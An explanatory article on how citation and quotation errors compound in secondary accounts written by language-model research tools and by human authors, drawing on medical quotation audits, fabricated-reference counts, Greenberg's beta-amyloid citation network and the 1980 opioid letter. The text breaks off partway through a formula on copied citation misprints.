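# How errors compound when language models write secondary accounts of other sources

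## What a secondary account is and how its errors add up

A secondary account is a text that reports, summarises or explains what other texts contain. Examples include review articles, encyclopedia entries, news stories about research, and the reports that language models (programs such as Claude or GPT that generate text) now write on request. Suppose researchers test 120 night-shift nurses and find that a twenty-minute nap before work raises their scores on a reaction-time test by 8%. The researchers call this score "alertness". A reviewer reads the paper and writes, "Short naps improve alertness in shift workers." Somebody then asks a language model for a report on workplace safety. The model retrieves the review and writes, "Naps make workers more alert and prevent accidents", with a link to the review.

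By the end, the report refers to workers in general instead of nurses, describes a test score as a state of mind, and includes accidents that were not in the source. Someone who reads only the report has no way to notice these errors.

The *source* is whichever text an account reports, so the nurse study is the source for the reviewer's sentence, and the review is the source for the model's. The other terms come from medicine, where researchers have been checking references by hand since the 1980s. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of fault. A *citation error* is a technical slip in the reference, such as a misspelled author or a wrong page number. A *quotation error* occurs when the writer credits a source with a claim that the source does not support. "Quotation" here includes paraphrase, so a writer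 can commit a quotation error without using quotation marks. The paper puts the share of faulty quotations at about one in six. The clause about accidents in the nap report is a quotation error even if its link works.

Auditors usually also grade these errors by severity. A major error seriously misrepresents the source, and the error about accidents would count as one. A minor error gets a detail wrong, as when one medical paper cited a study of "42 patients" that had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Two auditors could disagree about whether writing "workers" for "nurses" is major or minor.

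*Secondary quotation* means citing a text that only cites the original for the claim, as the model did when it linked to the review. Many auditors count this as an error even if the wording is right. Baethge and Jergas give three reasons: a reader who follows the reference does not find the claim in its original form, the reviewer gets credit that belongs to the people who produced the data, and secondary quotations have high error rates of their own. The second reason concerns fairness, while the other two affect whether readers end up believing something false.

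### How a model writes an account with citations

Several companies sell "deep research" tools, which search the web and return a long report with references. Descriptions of these tools divide the process differently. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, lists four stages, starting with a plan. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead model that gives subtasks to several "subagents", copies of a model that work in parallel. Five steps matter for following a claim from a web page to a sentence in the report.

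1. Search. The model turns the request into queries. For each hit the search engine returns a title, an address and a short snippet (*Deep Search*, the simpler fact-finding version, uses the same tools, according to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026)), and the model picks which pages to fetch on that thin evidence. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions consistently picked content farms, pages built to rank well in search engines, over academic PDFs further down the list.
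2. Extract passages. The model keeps the parts of each page that look relevant and drops the rest. A passage can be word-for-word accurate and still mislead once it has lost the paragraph that defined its terms. The nurse study's definition of alertness would probably sit in the methods section, which is easy to leave behind.
3. Summarise. The model writes notes on the passages in its own words. In Anthropic's system each subagent condenses what it found before passing it up to the lead model.
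4. Combine. The model writes the report, often from the notes alone. Where the notes leave a gap, it may fill the gap from memory, and this is the likeliest origin of the accidents.
5. Attach citations. The model can cite as it writes, or draft first and look for references afterwards. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two and found a consistent trade-off between how much of the text gets a citation and how often the citation is correct. Anthropic's system does it last, with a separate "CitationAgent" that goes through the finished report. A reference found this way may support the sentence perfectly well without being where the sentence came from.

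Engineers compare the process to the children's game of telephone, because the writer at one step often sees only what the previous step handed over. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) also use the comparison in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* Their method for tracing errors through such systems relies on distinguishing steps that introduce an error from steps that inherit one and pass it on faithfully. In the nap report, the model introduced the accidents but inherited the move away from nurses, which the reviewer had already made.

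### Four questions about one sentence

A reader can ask whether a sentence in a secondary account is true, whether it is in the cited source, whether it keeps the author's meaning, and whether the reader has the text that shows it. People often treat these questions as one, which causes much of the confusion about "accuracy".

A claim can be well supported by its source and still be false, as when an account faithfully reports a mistaken study. Baethge and Jergas note that a correct quotation of an invalid work still leaves the quoted fact compromised. A claim can also be true without support from its source. Naps may well prevent accidents, for example, but the review doesn't include that claim. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) documents research agents that reached the correct final answer from intermediate evidence that did not support it.

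*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard test for support. A passage *P* supports a sentence *s* if a hearer would be willing to affirm "According to *P*, *s*". The test deliberately ignores whether *s* is true, but it does require *s* to have a definite meaning. For example, nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing from the surrounding conversation that "he" is George Harrison and the moment is the release of his first solo album. The checker therefore expands the sentence into one that stands alone before testing it.

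Checking whether a sentence keeps the source's sense of a word is harder, because a sentence can pass the test and still mislead. Rashkin and colleagues judge a sentence by whether a generic hearer would accept it, and an ordinary hearer would accept "According to the study, naps raise alertness." But a reader who takes "alertness" to mean feeling awake will believe the study found something the researchers never measured. The author's definition, usage and examples show what the word meant, and these may be many pages away from the passage the checker has.

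Rashkin and colleagues' definition of attribution requires the system to supply the supporting passage along with the sentence. A link to a long PDF or a paywalled article doesn't meet this requirement, and a secondary quotation sends the reader to the wrong document. Writers need access too. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) found in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* that scholars report open-access papers more faithfully than closed ones.

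### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose each step distorts a claim with probability *e*, regardless of what happened at the other steps. The claim comes through one step intact with probability 1 − *e*, and through *n* steps with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. The share of claims distorted is therefore

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

If each of three steps introduces errors into 10% of the claims, 72.9% of the claims are still correct at the end (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729) and 27.1% are not. Adding the three error rates gives 30%, which is slightly too high because it counts some claims more than once. The sum is close enough when the error rate per step, *e*, is small.

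The same formula answers a different question if *n* is the number of claims in a report. With 50 claims and a 2% error rate for each, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that a careful reader will find at least one error. That 64% doesn't measure how bad the report is, since on average still only 2% of the claims are wrong.

According to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the formula assumes that every step fails independently and with the same probability, and that the result is right only if every step is right. Secondary accounts violate all three assumptions to some degree.

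The assumption that errors are independent is the most obvious one to fail. A model that misreads "alertness" once will probably misread it wherever the word comes up. Fifty claims with a 2% error rate still contain one error on average, but the errors are concentrated in fewer reports. In the extreme case, where all fifty claims are right or wrong together, 98% of reports are flawless and 2% are entirely wrong, so the chance of at least one error falls from 64% to 2%. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) presents the formula as an "intuition pump" for this reason, and also holds that clustering can make flawless output rarer than the formula predicts. That seems right only if an early misreading raises the average error rate above the rate measured on separate items.

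Clustering also makes it less effective to have a second model check the first, which is a popular remedy. If two checkers each missed 20% of errors independently, together they would miss only 4%, but different models tend to make mistakes in the same places. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the overlap is greater among more accurate models, so better models may not fix this. Both results concern questions that models answer from memory, and the overlap could be smaller when models check a sentence against a passage.

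The assumption of a single rate *e* fails too, since some claims are more fragile than others. Suppose half of all claims never get distorted and the other half face a 20% risk at each step. The average error rate at the first step is still 10%, but three steps now distort 24.4% of claims instead of 27.1%. Among claims still intact, the error rate falls from 10% to 8.9% to 7.8% because many of the fragile claims have already been distorted, even though the risk to each remaining claim is unchanged. The same problem has come up in research on AI agents. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate as they work through a task, but gave up the idea in 2026 because the rate seemed to decline. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the kind of curve that changed his mind cannot settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks,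 each with a constant failure rate, can produce it.

Zhao also ran four experiments on two openly available models and found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the *first* steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from longer lists in the prompt. The task was artificial, but if the result carries over to report writing, an error rate measured on short jobs will be too low for long ones.

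Some researchers argue that the formula greatly overstates the effect of length. Its best-known use is Yann LeCun's 2023 claim that language models are doomed on long outputs, because at a 1% error rate per token (a word or piece of a word), a 100-token text is entirely correct only 37% of the time. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) reply that only around one token in ten depends on distant context, that the rest get easier to predict as text accumulates, and that models often correct themselves later. They replace the single rate with two, one for *k* key tokens and a much lower one for the others, and suggest that *k* grows slowly or stops growing. They admit that nobody has yet measured these quantities together. Uneven error rates alone don't lower a report's chance of containing an error. If ten error-prone claims each have a 10% chance of being wrong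 and forty safe ones have none, the average is the same 2%, and the chance of at least one error is 65%. Length stops adding risk only if longer reports don't contain more error-prone claims, which is hard to believe when the extra pages bring in extra sources.

A better reason for optimism is that later steps can repair errors. The formula treats a distorted claim as lost for good, but a later step can go back to the original and correct it. If each step repairs a distorted claim with probability *r*, a distorted share *d* becomes *d*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *d*)*e* after the next step. The share then levels off at *e*/(*e* + *r*) instead of climbing towards 100%. When *e* is 10% and *r* is 30%, it levels off at 25%. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found that errors grew 17.2-fold in systems whose agents worked separately without checks, and 4.4-fold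 where a coordinating agent validated the work before combining it. Their tasks ranged from web browsing to software engineering, so the ratio may not hold for cited reports. However, when Hirsch and colleagues gave one system's report writer the original snippets instead of notes, the share of its statements that were properly supported rose by about five percentage points. Human scholarship repairs itself slowly by comparison. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, estimated that citations of a paper fell by an average of 14% after a published failure to replicate it.

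Consulting more sources corrects errors only if those sources are independent. If ten sentences in a report rely on one bad review, that review causes ten errors, and finding the same claim on several other pages proves little if those pages copied it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) put false claims into real news stories that at least eleven outlets had carried. It proposes grouping copies into chains and counting the chains instead of the articles. The problem gets worse when models' own output becomes source material. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) simulated this by feeding generated articles into the next round of writing. By the final round, the original false article and its early copies had dropped out of view, but some of its details still appeared in new articles. How often they appeared depended on the claim and the model.

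Finally, the formula assumes that accurate and distorted claims are equally likely to be passed on. Experiments in which people retell stories down a chain show that negative, social and stereotype-confirming material survives better than the rest, and language models that summarise the same stories show many of the same preferences, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*. Distortion often removes a qualification, which plausibly makes a claim more striking. If so, distorted claims will be repeated more often, and their share will grow even if nobody makes a new mistake. For example, if ten of a hundred claims are distorted and writers repeat those ten twice as often as the others, about 18% of the claims that readers then meet will be distorted.

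## How often medical papers misquote their sources

A report that draws on medical papers inherits their errors about each other. To measure how common these errors are, Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies that checked quotations in published medical articles against the cited sources. The studies came from 14 countries and covered 32,074 quotations made between 1984 and 2022. On average, 16.9% of the quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors affected 8.0% of quotations and minor errors 7.8%, while 5.3% were secondary quotations. These rates add up to more than 16.9% because all 46 studies reported a total, but only 36 reported major and minor errors and only 18 counted secondary quotations.

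Forty years of complaints about misquotation do not seem to have reduced it. Baethge and Jergas compared each study's error rate with the years its quotations came from and found almost no trend. The slope was −0.002 per year in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of wrong to right quotations), with an interval from −0.03 to 0.02. Starting from 16.9%, the two ends of that interval would take the rate to about 13% or about 20% after ten years, so the analysis could have missed a slow improvement.

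### How raters decide

The method has changed little since De Lacey and two colleagues checked 300 references in 1985. An auditor typically picks references at random from a set of articles, finds the sentences that cite them, obtains the sources and checks whether each source supports its sentence. In the better studies, two specialists do this separately. One error that De Lacey's audit classed as major was the statement that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. The cited sources did not mention the syndrome. The "42 patients" slip, from the same audit, counted as minor because it changes a number but not the point of the sentence.

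*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) collects other examples from the audits that show how raters separated major errors from minor ones. One paper stated that its human subjects had less lead in their blood than people with kidney failure usually have. It cited a study of rats whose kidney failure had persisted after their blood lead returned to normal. The raters called this a major error because the source contradicted the claim. Another paper reported no link between blood levels of retinol (vitamin A) and later cancer, though the study it cited had found no link with breast cancer specifically. Raters counted this error as minor, as they usually do with overgeneralisations, but it might matter to a reader who wanted to know about lung cancer.

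Raters can be lenient in other ways. Baethge took part in an audit that accepted sentences like "for a long time psychiatrists have debated X" if the references were examples of the debate, although strictly such a sentence needs a source on how long the debate has lasted. In their earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) conclude that most auditors work this way.

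Seven of the 46 studies reported how well their raters agreed, using a score called kappa. It is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The average was 0.73, and the scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.96. Suppose two raters each call 17 out of 100 quotations wrong. By chance they would agree on about 72 of the 100, and a kappa of 0.73 means that they actually agree on about 92. Both would reject the same 13 or so, and each would reject about four that the other accepts.

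Much of the disagreement probably concerns minor errors. Jergas and Baethge found one study that scored major and minor errors separately, and its kappa for minor errors was only 0.26. The 8.0% rate for major errors is therefore more reliable than the 7.8% rate for minor ones.

### Why the reviews give different totals

Jergas and Baethge put the total rate of quotation errors in medical papers at 25.4% in 2015, and Mogull put it at 14.5% in 2017. Most of the gap comes from the reviews using different denominators.

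Articles often cite the same reference more than once, so the error rate is lower when errors are divided by quotations instead of references. Mogull found four studies that had counted both, and they averaged 1.66 quotations per reference. He counted 804 errors in 3,337 references and an estimated 5,535 quotations, or 24 errors per 100 references and 14.5 per 100 quotations. Jergas and Baethge mostly used errors per reference in their 2015 review. When they switched to quotations for their 2025 review and recalculated the 28 studies from 2015, the total error rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%.

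Mogull's figure is lower still partly because he left out secondary quotations, which he put at 10.4% in the seven studies that reported them.

The error rate per quotation is a better measure of how likely a given sentence is to be wrong, but many auditors never counted quotations. Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number for 22 of the 46 studies they reviewed, using an average of 1.56 quotations per reference. The error rate was 12.7% in those 22 studies and 21.5% in the other 24, and they take the difference as a sign that their approach is conservative.

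The adjustment may be too conservative. Without it, the error rate in the 22 studies is near 20%, about the same as in the rest. We would expect this if many auditors had checked only one quotation per reference, which would make the number of references the right denominator. Mogull found that, of ten studies that reported errors per reference, four recorded the worst error among a reference's quotations, one recorded the mildest, one used the first quotation, and four did not explain their method. The true rate could well be nearer one in five than one in six.

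### From the average to a particular set of papers

The interval of 14.1% to 20.0% describes uncertainty about the average. Someone about to audit a new set of papers needs the prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would probably fall, which is 5% to 46%.

Baethge and Jergas could explain little of this spread. Neither the quality of the audit nor the number of references made a significant difference, and surgical papers had about the same total error rate as other medical papers. Journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often a journal is cited) had slightly lower error rates, but the link was too weak for readers to rely on.

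Mogull recalculated the error rates in two audits of orthopaedic journals and got 34.2% of quotations for one and 17.9% for the other, although the audits used similar methods and sampled papers from about the same years. Both included the American and British editions of the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, where their results were close: 22.8% and 20.0% for the American journal, 15.8% and 16.2% for the British. Much of the difference may therefore come from the other journals each team chose. If so, error rates depend more on the journal than on the specialty, and the average is a poor guide to any one paper.

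Differences between raters could also produce some of the spread. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) avoided this problem in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* by asking cited authors in every discipline the same questions. They emailed 127,928 researchers, showing each one a passage that cited their work, and 2,648 replied. Of these, 16.6% said the citation was not appropriate. The rate ranged from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering, a difference that could be due to chance.

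Another 1.6% of those who replied said that their article contradicted the passage citing it, and 6.5% said that it had nothing to do with the passage. Together they make up 8.1%, almost the same as the rate of major quotation errors in medicine, though the match may be partly luck. Only about 2% of the researchers answered, probably because spam filters stopped many of the emails, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Those who replied were also forgiving. About a quarter thought the citation oversimplified their article, but 43.7% of those still called it appropriate.

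### Psychology, general science and history

Psychology papers have a similar record. *The problem of miscitation in psychological science* (Cobb, Crumly and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,347 claims in 89 articles from eight leading journals with the studies they cited. It rated 81.2% of the claims as accurate. Another 9.3% left out an important nuance, and 9.5% completely mischaracterised the source.

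The *Supplemental Materials* to the study give the raters' reasons. One article stated that joint replacement is a risk factor for chronic opioid use. In the cited study, over a third of the patients who took opioids before surgery were taking them six months later, but few of the other patients were. The raters called the claim "somewhat accurate" because it omitted this difference. They marked as inaccurate another claim, that community connectedness is associated with less depression and anxiety, because the source found that connectedness predicted neither. That verdict is debatable, because the passage they quote describes an analysis that controlled for support from family and friends, and connectedness could still be associated with less depression without those controls.

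Psychologists seem to omit qualifiers more often when they write for outsiders. According to *Why citation accuracy matters in psychological science* (2025), an audit of briefs that the American Psychological Association sent to courts found that 7% of citations completely misrepresented the research and another 20% omitted key qualifiers.

The reported error rate is higher in general science than in medicine. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations from *Science*, *Nature* and three similar journals and found errors in 25%. According to Times Higher Education, they classed about half of these errors (12.9% of all citations) as "impossible to substantiate". For example, a paper might cite an earlier paper for its methods without describing them, so nobody could tell whether the methods had been changed. Such a statement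 may be true. Without this class the rate is 12.1%, which is lower than medicine's.

Jergas and Baethge wondered whether footnotes, which leave room to explain what a source contributes, make misleading quotations harder to get away with than a bare numbered list does. Historians use footnotes, but a team that included Smith and Cumberledge audited five history journals and found that 24.27% of citations did not support the claim, according to The College Fix's *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are inaccurate*. The comparison with medical papers is rough, but it doesn't support the idea.

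### References to papers that do not exist

Language models can also produce references to papers that don't exist, and some of these now reach print. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) searched for them in about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, and reported the results in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*. For every reference with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical literature, their software looked up the paper with that identifier and compared the details. A language model then screened out mismatches that looked like sloppy referencing, such as a shortened title. The software searched four databases for the remaining titles and counted a reference as fabricated if its title was in none of them.

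Out of 97.1 million references, 4,046 failed, or about 1 in 24,000. Major misquotations are well over a thousand times as common.

The count is probably too low, though. Three reviewers checked a sample of the results and confirmed 91% of the fabrications, but nobody estimated how many the software had missed. An invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, and the audit left out 23% of references, including any fakes listed without a number.

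Fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025, the 12-fold rise that most news stories reported. The share of papers with at least one fake rose less steeply, from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and then reached 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, since papers written with their help would have started to appear in mid-2024. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues also considered other causes, including more activity by paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. Review articles had 57% more fakes per paper than other types of article, which matters for secondary accounts because reviews are convenient to summarise.

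The news story about the audit contains a misquotation that de Lacey would have called minor. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, writes that "91% of 2,564 papers affected" had one or two fabricated references. There were 2,810 affected papers, of which 2,564 (91%) had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more.

### What a model takes over from the papers it reads

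Suppose a model writes background on a disease by taking 30 statements about earlier studies from the introductions of clinical papers, without reading the studies. At the average error rate for medical papers, about five of the statements will be wrong, two or three of them seriously. If the model also misstates 5% of what it reads, the share of wrong statements rises from 16.9% to about 21%.

The statements a language model repeats from a paper's introduction may also be less accurate than average, because introductions contain a lot of background. Wakeling and colleagues found that 27.2% of authors thought a citation oversimplified their work when it served as background, compared with 15% when it concerned a method or a tool. Papers may also have copied some of these errors from earlier papers.

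Comparing the model's sentence with the paper it read will not catch these errors, because the two match. The model could avoid them by opening the original study. If it instead copies the reference and cites the study without reading it, it misquotes the study too.

The 16.9% misquotation rate comes from audits of people, and the quotations date from 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT had had time to influence medical papers. Baethge and Jergas suspect that their estimate may be one of the last largely free of AI's influence. Models could misquote more often than the people in those audits, or less often, since they can check every claim against its original source, however tedious the work. Their error rates need to be measured separately, as the few existing measurements of invented references show. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*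 tested AI systems, some of them now dated, on questions about surgery for a malformation of the urethra. Reviewers could trace all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. They classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 as fabricated, a rate thousands of times higher than in published papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none of its 40, but 34 of those were vague mentions of guidelines and only three were fully verifiable.

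These counts measure only whether a reference exists, so they would not include errors where a real paper is cited for a claim it does not support.

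## How a claim changes as papers cite papers

The audits in medicine and psychology compared one quotation with one source at a time. Seeing how a claim changes over years of citation requires collecting every paper that makes the claim and following the references between them. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, did this for a belief about inclusion body myositis, a disease in which muscle fibres degenerate. Many specialists believed that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, the protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres.

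### Beta amyloid in muscle

Greenberg, a neurologist, searched 766 papers for statements about the belief. He found 242 that discussed it, with 675 citations between them to back up their statements. He noted which papers reported their own data on patients' muscle, and marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked the extracted text for 17% of the papers.

Ten papers had relevant data. Four supported the belief, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or refuted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, out of the thousands of fibres in a typical biopsy section.

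*Citation bias* is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, leaving about 13 for the other six. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so rivalry between teams does not explain the neglect. One of the two received no further citations from that laboratory, whose members cited other data papers on beta amyloid 104 times.

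*Amplification* is the growth of support for a claim through citations to papers that contain no data on it. If a review cites four data papers and ten later papers cite the review, those ten citations create forty chains from the later papers to the data. Between 1996 and 2007 the supportive citations in Greenberg's network grew sevenfold, to 636, while the supportive chains grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all chains. The chain count overstates the imbalance, since one well-placed review can multiply the chains without persuading anybody new. The citation count is a better guide, and it is still lopsided, with 636 supportive citations against 21 critical ones.

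*Invention* is the creation of facts by citation. Sometimes a writer cites a source for something it does not contain, or for the opposite of what it found. One study detected no beta amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and found them in only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited it as confirming the belief, and within ten years those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive chains. Writers also pass off conference abstracts as full papers. Greenberg found 17 such citations in seven papers.

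Greenberg's clearest example concerns timing. If beta amyloid builds up before the fibres show other damage, it is more likely to be the cause. One paper suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before the holes that form in the fibres. Greenberg calls this change from hypothesis to fact through citation alone "citation transmutation". Another group wrote that its earlier studies had "demonstrated" the order of events, but two of the three papers it cited had offered the order as a hypothesis and the third had not mentioned it. In all, 27 papers made some version of the timing claim, and nine of their 37 supporting citations led to papers that did not address it. *Micropublications*, which redraws this part of the network, points to a review in *Lancet Neurology* that gives the order as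 fact without any support.

The claim also appeared in funding applications. The US National Institutes of Health released nine successful proposals to Greenberg, and eight contained bias or invention. One applicant justified a study by stating that the build-up is an early event, and cited two papers. The first had offered this as a hypothesis, and the second had called it likely, citing the first.

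Greenberg then simulated a network in which every paper that supported the belief also acknowledged the critical data available when it appeared. An algorithm like those search engines use to rank web pages now placed five of the six neglected papers among the network's authorities. He concludes that belief would have been balanced without the bias. That holds only if specialists believe what such an algorithm ranks highly, and he did no experiments on whether the claim itself is true. The result does show how much the standing of the four famous papers depended on the neglect of the other six.

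Open criticism might not have helped much either. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined 613 articles that cited one of three papers exposing an academic myth. Of these, 468 affirmed the myth and only 40 opposed it.

### The 1980 letter on opioid addiction

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had examined the files of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four "reasonably well documented" cases of addiction, about one for every 3,000 people who received the drugs. They concluded that despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals, "development of addiction is rare in medical patients with no history of addiction".

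The conclusion applies only to hospital patients with no history of addiction, and the letter's title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", leaves out both limits. The data are also limited because patients who received "at least one" narcotic may have had only a single dose. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe opioids for years of back pain could learn almost nothing from the letter.

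Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017. Eleven other letters published in the same journal at about the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing article portrayed the letter. They found that 439 articles (72.2%) used the letter to support the claim that people who take opioids as treatment seldom become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital, so at least 322 did both. Some of the other articles that left out the hospital setting may have cited the letter to criticise it, in which case the omission does less harm.

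The citing authors changed the claim in different ways. CBS News quotes one who wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". This keeps the letter's limit on patients' history but changes a rare risk to no risk. Another wrote that addiction "rarely evolves in the setting of painful conditions", which drops both of the letter's limits and presents it as a finding about pain.

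Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the opioid crisis by reassuring doctors about long-term treatment. Citations rose sharply after the painkiller OxyContin was introduced in 1995, and more than doubled in 1996 according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. The timing fits this explanation, but it fits equally well if growing interest in prescribing opioids led authors to look for a reference. Here too, a retelling turned a hedged opinion into a finding. The team wrote that "we believe" the pattern "contributed", but New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) reported that, according to the article, misrepresentations of the letter "led to a dramatic increase" in prescribing.

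### Thirteen million citing sentences

Notorious cases may be unusual, so it helps to measure ordinary citations. Chen and colleagues did this using a large collection of full-text papers from many disciplines. Their software picked out sentences that report a finding from a single source, then looked for the matching result or conclusion in the cited paper. A model trained on human ratings scored how closely the information in the two sentences matched, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (completely the same). Most of the 13 million pairs scored around 3.5, halfway between "somewhat similar" and "mostly the same".

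To test whether claims degrade as they pass from paper to paper, researchers compared about 50,000 matched pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and year and cited the same claim from the same original, but one also cited an intermediary, a third paper that cites the original. The papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower for fidelity to the original.

The difference is 1.5% of the scale's four-point range, too small for a reader to notice in a single sentence. If it came entirely from sentences that scored a full point lower, they would be about one sentence in 17. It looks less trivial beside the other influences on fidelity, because the scores vary little, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.26. In the team's regression, open access to the cited paper goes with a gain of 0.024, and each year between the two papers goes with a loss of 0.007. Citing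 an intermediary therefore goes with about the same loss of fidelity as citing a paper eight or nine years older.

The scoring method misses some errors. Authors cite whole papers, so the software could not identify the specific sentence they meant. It instead used the highest score that any result or conclusion in the cited paper achieved, which gives an upper bound on fidelity. A sentence that misstates a paper's main finding can still score well if it resembles a side remark. Even a good match can hide a change of meaning. One of the team's own examples of high fidelity, with a score of 4.15, states that music and talking to the baby during pregnancy "might prevent" traits of autism. In the matched sentence, these were only "associated with" fewer autistic-like behaviours.

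Sentence-by-sentence scoring also cannot detect citation bias. Review articles had the highest fidelity of any publication type in the regression, yet reviews accounted for most of the amplification in Greenberg's network. Both can be true because a review can paraphrase every cited paper faithfully and still mislead readers through its choice of papers.

The estimate of the telephone effect uses citing an intermediary as a proxy for reading it. Authors may cite a paper they never opened, or cite it for an unrelated point. Authors in the comparison group may have read an intermediary without citing it, in which case the true effect is larger than 0.06. It could also be smaller, because papers that cite both the intermediary and the original may differ from the others in ways that matching by field and year does not remove. For example, they might blend more sources into each sentence.

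Chen and colleagues also found that when the intermediary had low fidelity to the original, the later paper tended to have low fidelity too. We would expect this if errors pass down the chain, but also if some findings are hard for anyone to summarise accurately.

### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

Citation also spreads the results of studies that were unsound to begin with. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) followed 1,330 retracted randomised trials, about 70% of them retracted for reasons that included problems with the data. Other researchers had pooled 312 of these trials in the meta-analyses of 847 systematic reviews, which combine the results of studies on the same question. Of the reviews, 38.3% appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted. The rest appeared earlier,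 when a check for retraction notices would have found none for these trials.

The team recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect reversed in 8.4%, statistical significance appeared or disappeared in 16.0%, and the size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. About four in five kept both the direction and the significance of their result. Meta-analyses that pooled few trials were the most likely to change.

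Sixty-eight reviews contained a result that changed substantially, and 157 guideline documents drew on those reviews. Not all 157 necessarily made wrong recommendations, because a guideline can cite a review without using the result that changed. One of the reviews compared droperidol with granisetron, two drugs against nausea after surgery. Sixteen of its 19 trials were later retracted, and without them the difference between the drugs disappeared. A guideline for anaesthetists cited the review but did not use that comparison. The review had also found that droperidol caused no more dizziness than a placebo, based on eight trials that have all since been retracted. Here the guideline did rely on the review's general message, and described the safety of such drugs as "well established".

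Xu and colleagues write that a single retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average, but that average covers only the 312 trials that reviews had pooled. Over all 1,330 retracted trials, the average is about 0.6.

### Copied errors and new ones

Those reviews repeated existing errors, while whoever first turned "may represent early changes" into a fact made a new one. It is usually hard to tell from the text alone whether an error was copied or new, but misprints offer a way. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, collected errors in the volume, page and year of citations to twelve celebrated physics papers. There are more than fifty likely ways to misprint a typical reference, so two people will seldom make the same misprint by chance. One of the papers had 4,301 citations, 196 of them misprinted. Those 196 included only 45 distinct misprints,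 one of which appeared 78 times.

If the first appearance of each misprint is a new slip and every repeat is a copy, the share of citers who did not copy is roughly

*R* ≈ *D* / *T*,

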